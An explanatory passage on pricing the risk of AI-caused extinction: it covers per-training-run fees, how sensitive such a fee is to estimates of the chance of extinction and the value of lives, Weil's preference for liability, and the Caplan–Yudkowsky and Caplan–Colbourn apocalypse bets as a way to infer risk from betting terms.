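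Honest experts can be wrong, and the scoring method cannot detect their errors. It measures whether an answer is surprisingly popular, which helps test sincerity but is a poor way to judge whether a disaster will happen. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout's sample question also covers only how much computing power the model uses. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one whose model used the same computing power. The old nuclear fees had the same fault. To avoid it, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards.

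The money would go towards safety research that developers choose together. The government would add more to a project's funding if several developers supported it, which favours research that helps the whole industry. Under the usual formula, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no extra money, but a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total.

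### How far the fee can move

The fee for extinction risk is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of what would be lost. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a value of $10 million a life, the fee is the same $80 billion as before. One could instead use $1 million a life, because most of the world is much poorer than the United States, or multiply the usual value by ten to account for future generations.

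| Value of what would be lost | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 quadrillion ($1 million a life) | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| $80 quadrillion ($10 million a life) | $8 billion | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| $800 quadrillion (with future generations) | $80 billion | $800 billion | $8 trillion |

A tenfold change in either number changes the fee tenfold. The developer in Weil's example expects to make $50 billion, so it would cancel the training run if the fee were $80 billion but go ahead if it were $8 billion. If each number could be ten times too high or too low, the fee could be anything from $800 million, which a large developer could easily afford, to $8 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

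Tenfold differences between estimates of extinction risk from AI are not unusual. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, have put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Trout reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put it at 10% to 20% within three decades. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and the chance for a single training run is even harder to judge.

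Weil points out that any programme to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A fee only makes the estimate visible. A fee that is far too low can still be useful, provided it falls when the risk does. With an $8 billion fee, a developer that halved the risk would save $4 billion, ten times the cost of the $400 million safety programme in the earlier example. With an $800 million fee, it would save $400 million and just break even.

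Weil still prefers liability to a tax of this kind. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. This is a good reason to wait and see what happens when the possible accidents are ones that courts and victims would survive. For extinction, a fee in advance is more direct because it doesn't depend on a near miss happening first.

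### Betting on the end of the world

If a market could estimate the chance of extinction, a government could use the market price to set the fee. Someone who bets on extinction couldn't collect after it happened, so the person betting against it would pay them upfront. The bettor would then repay a larger sum later if the world still existed.

Yudkowsky suggested an "apocalypse bet" in 2007. Suppose one person expects the world to end in 2020 and another expects 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, then receives two ounces a year until 2030. Each profits if their date is right. Yudkowsky hoped a market in such bets would produce a forecast.

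The economist Bryan Caplan has made two bets like this. In 2017 he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a $250 payment to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 on the same date. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet with someone else, and the stake was that large partly to show how seriously the bettors took their views (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*).

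Doubling money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year. Caplan saw the first bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. The second bet would return almost 19% a year over four years, but it runs for less than four years, so the return is slightly higher.

The chance that the world will end can't be inferred from these terms alone, because a fair price also depends on the risk that the borrower won't repay. If Caplan could safely earn 3% a year after inflation, $250 would grow to $281 in four years. An offer of $500 is then a fair price for a lender who sees a 44% chance that the world will end, if the borrower is certain to repay otherwise. If the lender also sees a 40% chance that a surviving borrower will be unable or unwilling to repay, the same $500 is fair when the chance of the world ending is only 6%.

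Repayment is a serious worry because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. As *Betting on Bad Futures* explains, the borrower may have spent everything by the predicted date, and a lender who foresees this won't make the bet. Collateral would protect the lender, but the borrower would have to lock up money they wanted to spend while they still could.

Hanson made the even more basic objection that a bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends, and Yudkowsky later accepted it. If Colbourn could borrow $250 at 10% a year above inflation, he would owe $366 after four years instead of $500. Believers who can get ordinary loans have no financial reason to accept worse terms, so a large market in apocalypse bets would tend to settle near ordinary interest rates. Those rates change for many reasons unrelated to extinction, so a government that used them to set its fee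 would be guessing.

Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds. Suppose someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within four years borrows $10,000 at 10% a year. By their own estimate, they have an 80% chance of owing about $14,600 at the end. Their expected repayment is about $11,700, so the loan is a bad deal unless they badly want the money now.
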